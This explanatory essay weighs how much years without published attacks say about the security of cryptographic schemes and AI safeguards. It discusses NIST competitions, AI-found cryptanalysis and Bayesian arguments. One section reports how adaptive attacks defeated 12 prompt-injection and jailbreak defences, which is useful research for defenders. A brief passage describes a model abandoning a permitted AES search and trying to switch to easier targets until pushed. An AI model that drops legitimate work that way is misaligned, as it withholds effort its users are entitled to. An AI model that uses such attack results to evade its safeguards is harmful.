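A more closely studied assumption was challenged on 30 November 2026. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers, depends on the difficulty of a problem called Module-LWE. In the problem's simplest form, an attacker must recover secret numbers from many equations, each with a small random error added. This amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography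 results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure, in effect treating structured lattices as no easier to break than others.

Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company used unreleased Claude models to find the attack. Anthropic had shared the results with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, two weeks before publishing them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n) for a fixed number of structured components, where n measures the size of each component.

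If we ignore constants and take the cost to be n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2^64 to 2^81. If the cost grew as 2^n, the same doubling would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the components larger therefore adds far less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

The constants in the formula are enormous. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still far too many to carry out. The new attack does not make ML-KEM easier to break, so it is not even a certificational attack on it. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the formula does not directly describe how their security grows.

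So the result undermines a belief about how the difficulty of the problem grows. The standards depend on the assumption that the problem is too hard to solve at the sizes they use, which still stands, although the evidence for it is weaker than it was. Ryan's answer to whether the standards are broken is "Not yet", and CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon. The panel advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine schemes that depend on different mathematics.

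On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up the transition, citing reports from Anthropic and the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US bodies had announced a day earlier that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. NIST gave its assessment within three days of publication, whereas Ryan had expected the matter to take weeks or months to sort out.

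The damage to another lattice scheme is more concrete. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with a model called Mythos Preview, halved the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme still under consideration as a NIST standard. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, would cut the work of an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

In the November results, Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the schemes without extra structure. CIRG counts these failed searches, together with new theoretical results in favour of unstructured lattices, as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they put into each.

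### What a machine can check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. To get the 2004 proof of OCB2 past a checker, Rogaway would have had to show that OCB2 always follows the rules for XEX*, which it does not. The theorem for OCB3 would also have needed to include the condition about short nonces to pass a checker. Someone would still have had to copy that condition into the specification.

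Proof checkers are much less help against bad definitions. Koblitz and Menezes describe a machine-verified, roughly 5,000-line implementation of TLS 1.2 whose proof does not account for timing attacks. For TLS 1.3, researchers produced a machine-checked proof covering connections in which both sides already share a key, and others analysed such connections by hand and with automated tools. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron still found an attack on these connections that deceives a client about who is at the other end. They traced the failure to gaps in the earlier models.

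Nobody has a proof that AES or Module-LWE is hard to break, so no proof checker can confirm it. A proof that problems like Module-LWE are hard in general would also show that P is different from NP, which is a famous open problem in computer science. For now, the evidence for these assumptions is the reported results of attempts to break them by capable people and, recently, AI models.

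## How often do cryptographic schemes and AI defences that looked sound fail later?

EPBC lasted 27 years, from 1997 to 2024, before anyone published a working attack on it, and OCB2 lasted 14. Both schemes were chosen because they failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such failures are. For that, we need a list of schemes drawn up before anyone knew which would fail.

In 2017 NIST published a list of 69 schemes for anyone to attack. They were the complete submissions to its competition for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers (a signature scheme lets readers check who wrote a message). ML-KEM and ML-DSA eventually came out of this competition. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counted how many of the 69 had been broken.

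### The count

NIST required that breaking any submission take at least as much computation as searching every AES-128 key, which it estimated at 2^143 elementary operations. Bernstein calls a scheme broken if a published attack breaks the smallest version its designers proposed in 2017 with less computation than that. He ignores software mistakes and attacks that work only on later revisions. He treats a scheme as unbroken if it is unclear from the literature how much computation an attack needs. His totals are therefore minimums, and he repeatedly warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

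| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken when round one ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The 33 broken schemes failed to different degrees. For 20 of them, researchers had demonstrated an attack or described one that was obviously fast. The attack on WalnutDSA, for example, forged signatures in under a second. For the other 13, Bernstein lists attacks estimated to take between 2^35 and 2^121 steps. The slowest of these are impractical and count as breaks only because they take fewer steps than the scheme's claimed security level.

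Bernstein first tested the optimistic guess that a submission has at least a 90% chance of being secure. If each scheme had independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of 33 or more failures among the 69 would have been about 1 in 740 trillion. The chance of 12 or more failures among the 48 that survived round one would have been about 1 in 450, and the chance of 10 or more among NIST's 28 would have been about 1 in 4,000.

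Bernstein then asked whether NIST had chosen better than if it had picked 28 of the 48 survivors at random. A random pick would have had at most a 0.75% chance of including 10 or more bad schemes from a group that contained no more than 12. By this test, NIST did significantly worse than chance. A more conventional test takes the 12 failures as given. A random 28 would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time, which is much weaker evidence. Both tests also assume that schemes fail independently, and he concedes that they don't. One paper accounts for four of NIST's ten failures, and another for two more.

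Bernstein offers two possible reasons why NIST's choices did worse. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may tend to be less secure. Or its selection may have drawn attackers to the 28 schemes it chose, in which case the other 20 look safer only because fewer people have examined them, as happened with IOBC.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2023, but one later result fits the idea that attention matters. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack old competition entries. Anthropic's Mythos 5 recovered the secret key of KINDI, one of the 20 schemes that NIST passed over. KINDI's designers had left out a standard check during decryption, relying on a proof that the scheme was secure without it, but the proof depended on a false lemma. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported the flaw. By Bernstein's definition, KINDI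 would presumably bring the total number of failures to 34 of 69, and the number among the 20 to three.

Fluri and colleagues also give a broader count, using a stricter definition of failure. They collected 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, leaving out every winner except AES. They list 47 with known practical attacks and mention four more whose practical attacks take too long to run in their benchmark. Together, these 51 are 28% of the candidates, close to the 29% of Bernstein's 69 for which somebody had demonstrated an attack or described an obviously fast one.

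### Schemes that fell late, and one that has not

Three signature and encryption schemes failed after experts had selected them.

- SFLASH was a signature scheme for cheap smart cards. NESSIE, a European project to evaluate cryptography, recommended it in 2003. In 2007 Dubois, Fouque, Shamir and Stern showed how to forge signatures after a few minutes of preparation.
- Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was a finalist in NIST's competition. In 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average, using an ordinary laptop.
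- SIKE, an encryption scheme, reached the fourth round of the competition in 2022. A few weeks later, two groups independently published fast attacks. One of them broke the version meant to match AES-128 in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

AES is the usual example of a scheme that has lasted. It has been a standard since 2001. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026) reports that AES has withstood everything significant people have tried, including substantial unpublished testing by the NSA.

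Cryptanalysts have nevertheless published many attacks on AES. The cipher repeats the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times when it uses a 128-bit key, and cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer rounds. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks before Anthropic's recent work took about 2^16 steps against five rounds, 2^40 against six and 2^99 against seven. Engineers can therefore see roughly how close attackers have come. They had no such information about EPBC for its first ten years, because nobody had published an attack on any version of the mode before Mitchell's mistaken one.

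These four schemes are not a random sample. People remember SIKE and Rainbow because they failed late and suddenly. AES beat 14 other ciphers in a competition, and cryptographers still study it partly because it has held up. Most researchers lose interest in a scheme once it is badly broken, so the schemes studied for decades are mostly ones that survived. Bernstein points out a similar bias in how schemes are selected. Anyone who excludes schemes already known to be broken will seem to have a perfect record when they choose, and the failures take years to appear.

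The 69 submissions are also unrepresentative of cryptography as a whole, because they are all public-key schemes. Such schemes need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, except for whoever holds a secret. Green observes that people have found only a handful of suitable problems and that too few researchers have analysed them. Designers of ciphers such as AES don't need such a problem, so they can make the structure as messy as they like.

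But new ciphers may not do much better in their first year. In earlier work on the 15 entries to the AES competition, Bernstein estimated that about a third of new schemes would be publicly broken within 12 months. In the post-quantum competition, attackers broke 21 of 69 submissions, or 30%, in a little over a year.

Sorting schemes into broken and unbroken also hides gradual losses of security. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on Bernstein's blog, describes a lattice scheme from 2010 whose designers expected an attack to take about 2^150 operations. Since then, many papers have each removed a few bits of security. FrodoKEM, a later scheme based on the 2010 one, needed much larger lattices. More small speedups for lattice attacks appeared in October and December 2025.

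### Defences for machine learning

Before chatbots became popular, much of the research on attacking machine-learning systems concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. A typical case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers published many defences, and others later tested them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined a set of newer defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues did the same in 2020.

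According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken defences published at top conferences. One approach held up reasonably well. Developers generated new attacks throughout a model's training, each optimised against the model at that point. This protected the model, but only against the kinds of attack they had used.

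Nasr and colleagues then ran a similar check on 12 defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. Two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten dealt mainly with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI system reads while working for its user.

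Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate was 2%. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used a benchmark's fixed list of attacks. They then tried adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence and adjusted according to the results.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
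|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
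| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't show how often defences fail in general. The attackers had unlimited computing power because the aim was only to find out whether each defence could be beaten. An attack that needs days of computing on expensive hardware would still put off some real attackers.

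The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. A developer who relied on that search alone would have concluded that the defence held in nearly a third of those tests.

Only two of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, so the evidence about jailbreaks is limited. Most of the tests also covered one defence at a time, while companies tend to combine several. But Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers and recommend them only as one part of a larger defence.

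### Did early survival predict later survival?

In the post-quantum competition, attackers broke 30% of the submissions in the first year or so. Over the next five years they broke a quarter of the remaining 48, or about 6% a year. A scheme that had survived the first round was therefore much less likely to be broken in any later year than a new submission was in its first.

NIST's approval was a poor guide to whether a scheme was secure. The schemes it selected failed more often than those it passed over, although this may be because attackers gave them more attention.

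The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were recent. The descriptions they cite all date from 2024 or 2025, and the one for MetaSecAlign appeared about three months before their paper. All the defences had looked sound in their original evaluations, but those results were almost useless for predicting how they would fare later. Nasr and colleagues observe that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to beat with a new attack.

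The two records probably differ so much because survival meant different things. To survive round one, a scheme had to withstand a year of attacks by outsiders who had its full specification and designed their attacks around it. The attacks began almost immediately, and the first breaks appeared before the end of 2017. A language-model defence could pass a typical evaluation by withstanding only attacks written before it existed, or a general-purpose method that nobody had adapted to it.

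Nobody has comparable figures for AI defences that withstood a year of adaptive attacks. Such defences might well do better in later years, as the encryption schemes did. Attackers got past even the best defence in the 2025 tests, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

In both fields, a few people did much of the checking. Beullens and another cryptographer, Lorenz Panny, each contributed to four of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's list. Carlini co-wrote the re-examinations of machine-learning defences in 2017, 2018 and 2025, and Tramèr worked on those in 2020 and 2025. Both also co-wrote *CryptanalysisBench*. If these people had chosen other projects, several of these schemes and defences might still have no published attack.

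### What AI models found in 2026

The number of capable attackers grew in 2026, when AI models began to produce new cryptanalysis. HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic weakened with Mythos Preview, had entered a separate NIST competition for signatures. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* says the second round ended on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of public cryptanalysis. HAWK was one of the nine schemes that advanced to the third round.

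By June, Anthropic had sent HAWK's designers an attack on the scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's team withdrew the scheme the next day, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting.

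For HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or by a factor of 67 million. The damage to the larger versions is less certain. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size, but *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the security of HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from 128, and only speculatively as low as 81. Nobody could carry out the attack on HAWK-512.

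The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks the model applied known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before. Two years of expert review had therefore not exhausted even the published methods.

In Anthropic's other main result, Claude achieved a 200- to 800-fold speedup of the best attack of its type on AES with seven of its ten rounds. Green considers this a modest advance on work from 2013, since the attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen blocks. Sending that much data at 400 gigabits a second would take about 400 trillion years.

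In its first runs on AES, the model reported that it had found nothing because AES was the most studied block cipher in existence, and it tried to switch to easier targets. It found the main idea for the attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

The gains were larger for LEA, a less famous cipher that is part of an international standard for devices with little computing power. LEA has 24 rounds, and the full cipher remains unbroken. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

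Fluri and colleagues tested five models more systematically, on 142 schemes for which they knew of no practical attack or only a slow one. Together, the models broke 14 at full strength. Ten of these breaks relied on bugs in the designers' software, two on gaps in the specification, and only two, those of KINDI and SpoC, on flaws in the design itself.

SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme from a NIST competition that ran from 2019 to 2023. One version skips the initial scrambling step when a message is empty. An attacker who makes two encryption requests, one for an empty message, can recover the entire 128-bit key. Two models found this attack independently, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened or smaller versions of SpoC.

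The five models also missed some published attacks. Each broke between 32 and 42 of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, but none broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact LWE within the time allowed. They often identified the right approach but failed to turn it into working code. If SIKE had still been unbroken in July 2026, a search like this one could easily have failed to find an attack on it.

Aumasson thinks the most informative result may be that Mythos found no stronger attack on AES. He doubts that language models will break any established cipher, because designers remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could reason about and people have already explored the main methods of attack extensively. He adds that researchers have spent thousands of hours attacking these ciphers, and that most of this work was never published because it failed.

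Those unpublished hours make it hard to tell how much people searched for attacks in a year when none were published. Before 2026, a year without an attack on HAWK reflected whatever a small group of specialists had found time to try. Anthropic's model achieved more against HAWK in 60 hours than they had in two years. From now on, a year without a published attack could reflect far more effort, but only if somebody has paid to have a model attack the scheme; otherwise, it may still mean that hardly anyone looked.

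## How much should a period without published attacks raise confidence?

In 1895 the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited his colleague Dugald Bell with the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Bell did not always follow it. In 1897 he argued that the sea had not covered the country during the ice age, because it would have left traces in countless places and geologists had found hardly any.

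In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober worked out when an argument from absence is a good one. He compares how probable the absence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The further apart these probabilities are, the stronger the evidence. One of his examples is a failure to find a fossil intermediate between two species. Few animals leave fossils that anyone finds, so this failure is only slightly more likely if the species have separate ancestors than if they share one. It is evidence for separate ancestry, but so weak that ignoring it does little harm.

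How much the absence of published attacks should raise confidence in a scheme depends on how likely the public would have been to hear of an attack by now if one existed.

### Three chances multiplied

Suppose a scheme is either sound or weak, where "weak" means that some attack succeeds under a stated threat model. A correct attack on a weak scheme appears in print only if somebody competent searches for one, finds it and publishes it. Let q be the chance that all of this has happened by now:

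q = P(searched) × P(found, if searched) × P(published, if found)

If the scheme is weak, the chance of silence is 1 − q. Assume for the moment that a sound scheme always yields silence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis (its probability before the observation) by the chance that it would produce what we observed. With even prior odds, the chance that a scheme is weak after a period of silence is:

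P(weak, given silence) = ½(1 − q) / [½(1 − q) + ½] = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

The three schemes in this table and their probabilities are invented. The last three columns show the chance that a scheme has a weakness after a period without published attacks, starting from different priors.

| Invented scheme | Searched × found × published | q | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
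| Obscure | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.09 | 9% | 48% | 78% |
| Public and heavily studied | 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 | 2% | 16% | 43% |
| Heavily attacked, but attackers rarely publish | 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 | 8% | 45% | 77% |

If a weakness is as likely as not to begin with, the absence of published attacks on the obscure scheme lowers that chance by only two percentage points. It lowers the chance only slightly more for the heavily attacked scheme, although people search for attacks on it just as hard as they do on the heavily studied one, because q can't be larger than its smallest factor. Even if attackers were certain to find any weakness, a 20% chance of publication would leave the chance of a weakness above 44%. Persuading the existing attackers to publish would therefore help an outsider judge that scheme a great deal, while hiring more attackers would hardly help.

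Lowering the chance of a weakness from 50% to 5% requires a q of about 95%. Each of the three factors would then have to be around 98%, which is a demanding standard for any research community.

The prior probability that a scheme or defence is weak matters as much as the absence of published attacks. For a new public-key scheme, 50% is a fair starting point, since attackers broke 48% of the 69 that Bernstein counted. For a language-model defence that has faced only old attacks, 80% may be too low, since Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 that they tested. Starting from 80%, the absence of published attacks still leaves a 43% chance of weakness, even after heavy study.

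### Why years are a poor measure

People often state a scheme's record in years, which makes sense only if the chance of discovering an attack is similar each year. The next table starts from even odds that the scheme is weak and uses three invented patterns of discovery. The percentages are again the chance that the scheme is weak, given that nobody has published an attack.

| Chance that an existing weakness becomes public | After 10 years | After 27 years | After 50 years |
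|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 37% | 20% | 7% |
| 5% in year 1, 2.5% in year 2, 1.7% in year 3, and so on (5% divided by the year's number) | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| 5% in year 1, then half as much each year | 47% | 47% | 47% |

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves a theorem about such patterns for an organisation that keeps searching for attacks and repairing what it finds. Even if the chance of discovery shrinks from round to round, the organisation will eventually repair the weakness with probability 1, as long as the chances add up to infinity. The first two patterns in the table meet this condition, but the third doesn't. Its chances add up to only 10%, so a weakness has about a 90% chance of never being found.

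In the second pattern, any flaw is certain to be found eventually, but this can take so long that 50 years without a published attack lower the estimated probability of a flaw only from 50% to 44%. EPBC was probably closer to the second or third pattern than to the first, since interest in modes of its type had faded by 2013.

Discovery can also start slowly and speed up. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that security flaws tend to depart from the pattern software engineers expect, in which people find the easy bugs first and discovery is fastest just after release. The study covered 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. For each release, it compared the time until the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second.

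The first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues called this early calm the honeymoon effect. If flaws came to light at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer about half the time and the median ratio would be 1, so the effect is real but moderate. The share of releases with a longer first wait ranged from 49% in 2004 to 71% in 2002. Many releases share code, so the 700 releases amount to fewer than 700 independent observations.

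Clark and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to attackers' familiarity with a product, not to the quality of its code. In 77% of releases, the first flaw also affected an earlier version, so it was not easy to find, since people had already overlooked it at least once. The ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code. The researchers suggest that finding one flaw may teach attackers where to look, leave them with useful tools, or draw in others who sense weakness.

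Some releases had no honeymoon because they shipped with a flaw that was already public. When Clark and colleagues accounted for these releases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0. A new version can therefore be vulnerable to known attacks through reused code, and testers should try those attacks before counting any days without a published attack as evidence of robustness.

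None of the 38 products was a cipher or an AI model, so the 110-day figure doesn't apply to those systems. But their attackers plausibly also need time to learn a new system, which would make a period without published attacks weaker evidence soon after release than an equally long period later. If a developer replaces a safeguard every few months, attackers may never learn any one version well.

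Better searchers can also suddenly find flaws that have gone unreported for years. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them 10 or 20 years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, a system known mainly for its security, for 27 years, as long as EPBC went without a working published attack. The lack of earlier reports reflected what people could find with the tools they had.

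Publishing a flaw after finding it also takes time. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the same model produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms checked 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. By 22 May 2026, only 88 of the findings had been published as security advisories. Anyone judging those projects by their advisories that day would have missed well over a thousand confirmed flaws.

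### When a published attack is wrong

The formula holds only if nobody publishes an attack on a sound scheme. But researchers make mistakes, as Mitchell did with EPBC in 2007, and could just as easily make them about a sound scheme. Let e be the chance that somebody publishes a mistaken attack, and suppose for simplicity that e is the same for sound and weak schemes.

The inference from silence then hardly changes. The chance of silence is 1 − e for a sound scheme and (1 − q)(1 − e) for a weak one, so the factor 1 − e cancels and the result is (1 − q)/(2 − q) as before. What changes is how far to trust a published attack that nobody has checked:

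P(weak, given a published attack) = [q + (1 − q)e] / [q + (1 − q)e + e]

With an invented e of 5% and even odds that each scheme is weak beforehand, a published attack makes the heavily studied scheme 94% likely to be weak, but the obscure one only 73%. A correct attack on the obscure scheme was unlikely to appear even if the scheme was weak, so an attack that does appear is more likely to be mistaken. The gap would be smaller in practice, because a scheme that few people study also attracts fewer mistaken attacks.

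A mistaken attack also discourages other people from searching. Between 2007 and 2015, anyone who believed Mitchell's paper had little reason to look for another way to break EPBC. When Di and colleagues refuted the paper, EPBC had gone 18 years without a valid published attack, but for eight of those years the chance that anyone was searching was probably close to zero. Although EPBC turned out to be weak, the refutation did add some evidence in its favour, because Di and colleagues had also looked for another attack and failed to find one. If a team like theirs had a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness and was sure to publish it, their failure would lower the chance of a weakness from 50% to 33%.

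For AI safeguards e is probably higher, because automatic scoring is unreliable. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase and that the scoring program had counted as compliance. The paper estimates that simple scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 1 in 100 attempts really succeeds, such a scorer would flag 90 real successes and 2,970 harmless replies in 10,000 attempts, so only about 3% of its reports would be correct. Human checking helps a good deal, but 174 of the 1,900 reported flaws that outside firms checked for Anthropic turned out not to be real.

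### No successes in n trials

Sometimes we know how many attempts failed, and not just that nobody has published a success. Statisticians have a simple rule for this case, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons. If an event has probability r in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives:

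r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The rule of three works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the rule's upper limit, the probability of at least one event would have been more than 95%. Even for 20 trials, the rule gives a limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, these records were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series.

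The same arithmetic applies to a list of harmful prompts. Kaur (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59% of the time.

The prior matters again when the goal is a single best estimate instead of an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened. After 520 trials without a success, two common priors of this kind give expected rates of 1 in 522 and 1 in 1,042. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and so recommends using whatever is already known about the problem.

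The rule of three puts an upper limit on the average success rate over inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs that way. Suppose a tester in 2010 had sent a billion random forgeries to a receiver using OCB2 with a 128-bit tag. Almost certainly none would have passed, and the rule would have given an upper limit of 3 in a billion. That limit would have been correct for random forgeries, yet the forgery published in 2018 succeeds every time. Kaur makes the more general point that harmful inputs may be vanishingly rare in the test and make up nearly everything an attacker sends, so without some assumption linking the two, a test in which no attack succeeds puts no limit on the attacker's success rate.

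Testing with skilled attackers is closer to a real attack but provides far fewer trials. If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the prompts aren't independent. After one failed campaign, the upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, which rules out very little. The limit falls to 45% after five independent failed campaigns and to just under 10% after 30. These limits apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and access.

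### When long survival is good evidence

Survival can still be strong evidence that a scheme is robust. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that, under a few mild conditions, looking for an argument for a claim and finding none lowers the probability of the claim. Here the claim is that the scheme is weak, and the arguments for it are working attacks. The conditions are that we are unsure how many attacks exist, that a larger number makes it more likely both that the scheme is weak and that somebody would have found an attack, and that if we knew the number, the failure to find any would add no further information about whether the scheme is weak.

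The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on q. Eva and Hartmann also warn against counting the missing arguments on only one side. Before 2007, the lack of a published attack on EPBC counted slightly in its favour, but its lack of a security proof counted against it.

The evidence becomes strong when many separate searches fail. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of being weak and, if it is, each of five teams independently has a 50% chance of finding the weakness and a 90% chance of publishing what it finds. If none publishes an attack, the probability that the scheme is weak falls to about 5%. With ten teams, it falls to about 0.3%.

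Real teams, however, read the same papers and use the same methods. If there is a 10% chance that none of them could find an existing weakness, then after ten teams find nothing there is still a 9% chance that the scheme is weak, and more such teams cannot lower it further. A searcher with different strengths can, so the fact that Mythos Preview found no attack on full AES, after doing so much damage to HAWK, is some evidence that AES is secure.

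How much a period without published attacks should raise confidence depends partly on how good the searchers are. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, which means running the same search on a target known to be vulnerable. Fluri and colleagues came close to doing this for cryptography, since each AI model they tested broke most of the schemes with known practical attacks. The models may have learned those attacks from the published literature, so their success rate on undiscovered weaknesses is probably lower.

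AES comes closer to meeting these conditions than any other scheme discussed so far. Its full design has always been public, and anyone who broke it would be famous. The steady flow of attacks on versions with fewer rounds shows that competent people are still searching and publish even small advances, so two of the three factors in q must be high. EPBC had no such record of partial attacks before 2007, which should have made a reader suspect that nobody was trying to break it.

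For a period without published attacks to raise confidence, the scheme must also have stayed the same. OCB1 had been public for several years when Rogaway proposed OCB2, but the 2018 forgery exploits a change he made in OCB2, so the years OCB1 went unbroken were no evidence about the part that failed.

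## Who is looking for attacks, and would the public hear of one?

AES has a long public record in large part because academic cryptographers build their careers partly by publishing new attacks. Designers also invite attacks by entering competitions, as Recacha did with ++AE. Cryptographers can read a mode's specification, program it at home and attack it under a key they choose, and the designer can't stop them or even find out.

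People who look for jailbreaks in the leading models usually have to test them on the developer's servers, where the developer can see every attempt, close the account behind it, and set conditions for anyone who wants approval to test. The developer therefore has a good deal of control over who looks for attacks on its safeguard and what they may publish.

### What IBM and the NSA kept to themselves

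Cryptographers who work for or closely with governments have often had reasons not to publish. In the early 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main US cipher before AES, and the US government adopted it in 1977 after consulting the NSA. DES scrambles data with eight small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

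In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of plaintexts, P and P′, that differ in a chosen pattern of bits. DES mixes in each part of its key, K, by exclusive-or, which leaves the difference unchanged:

(P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′

The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the S-boxes without knowing the key. If one input difference produces a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can trace the most likely path through the rounds, then use the pairs that followed it to test guesses about the last part of the key.

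The best version of the attack on all 16 rounds of DES was barely practical because it needed 2^47 chosen blocks, or a pebibyte of text. Breaking FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the late 1980s, took a few thousand blocks at most. Biham and Shamir also found that even small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, who worked on the design at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team knew about the method by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret. Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead over other countries.

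For 16 years, the public literature contained no differential attacks because the people who knew how to make them had agreed to keep them secret. Their silence made outsiders too suspicious of DES and too trusting of other ciphers. FEAL's designers, for example, built a cipher vulnerable to an attack IBM had known about for more than a decade. But the insiders had probably not found every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which eventually needed less data than differential cryptanalysis to break DES. DES's S-boxes show little sign that IBM designed them to resist it.

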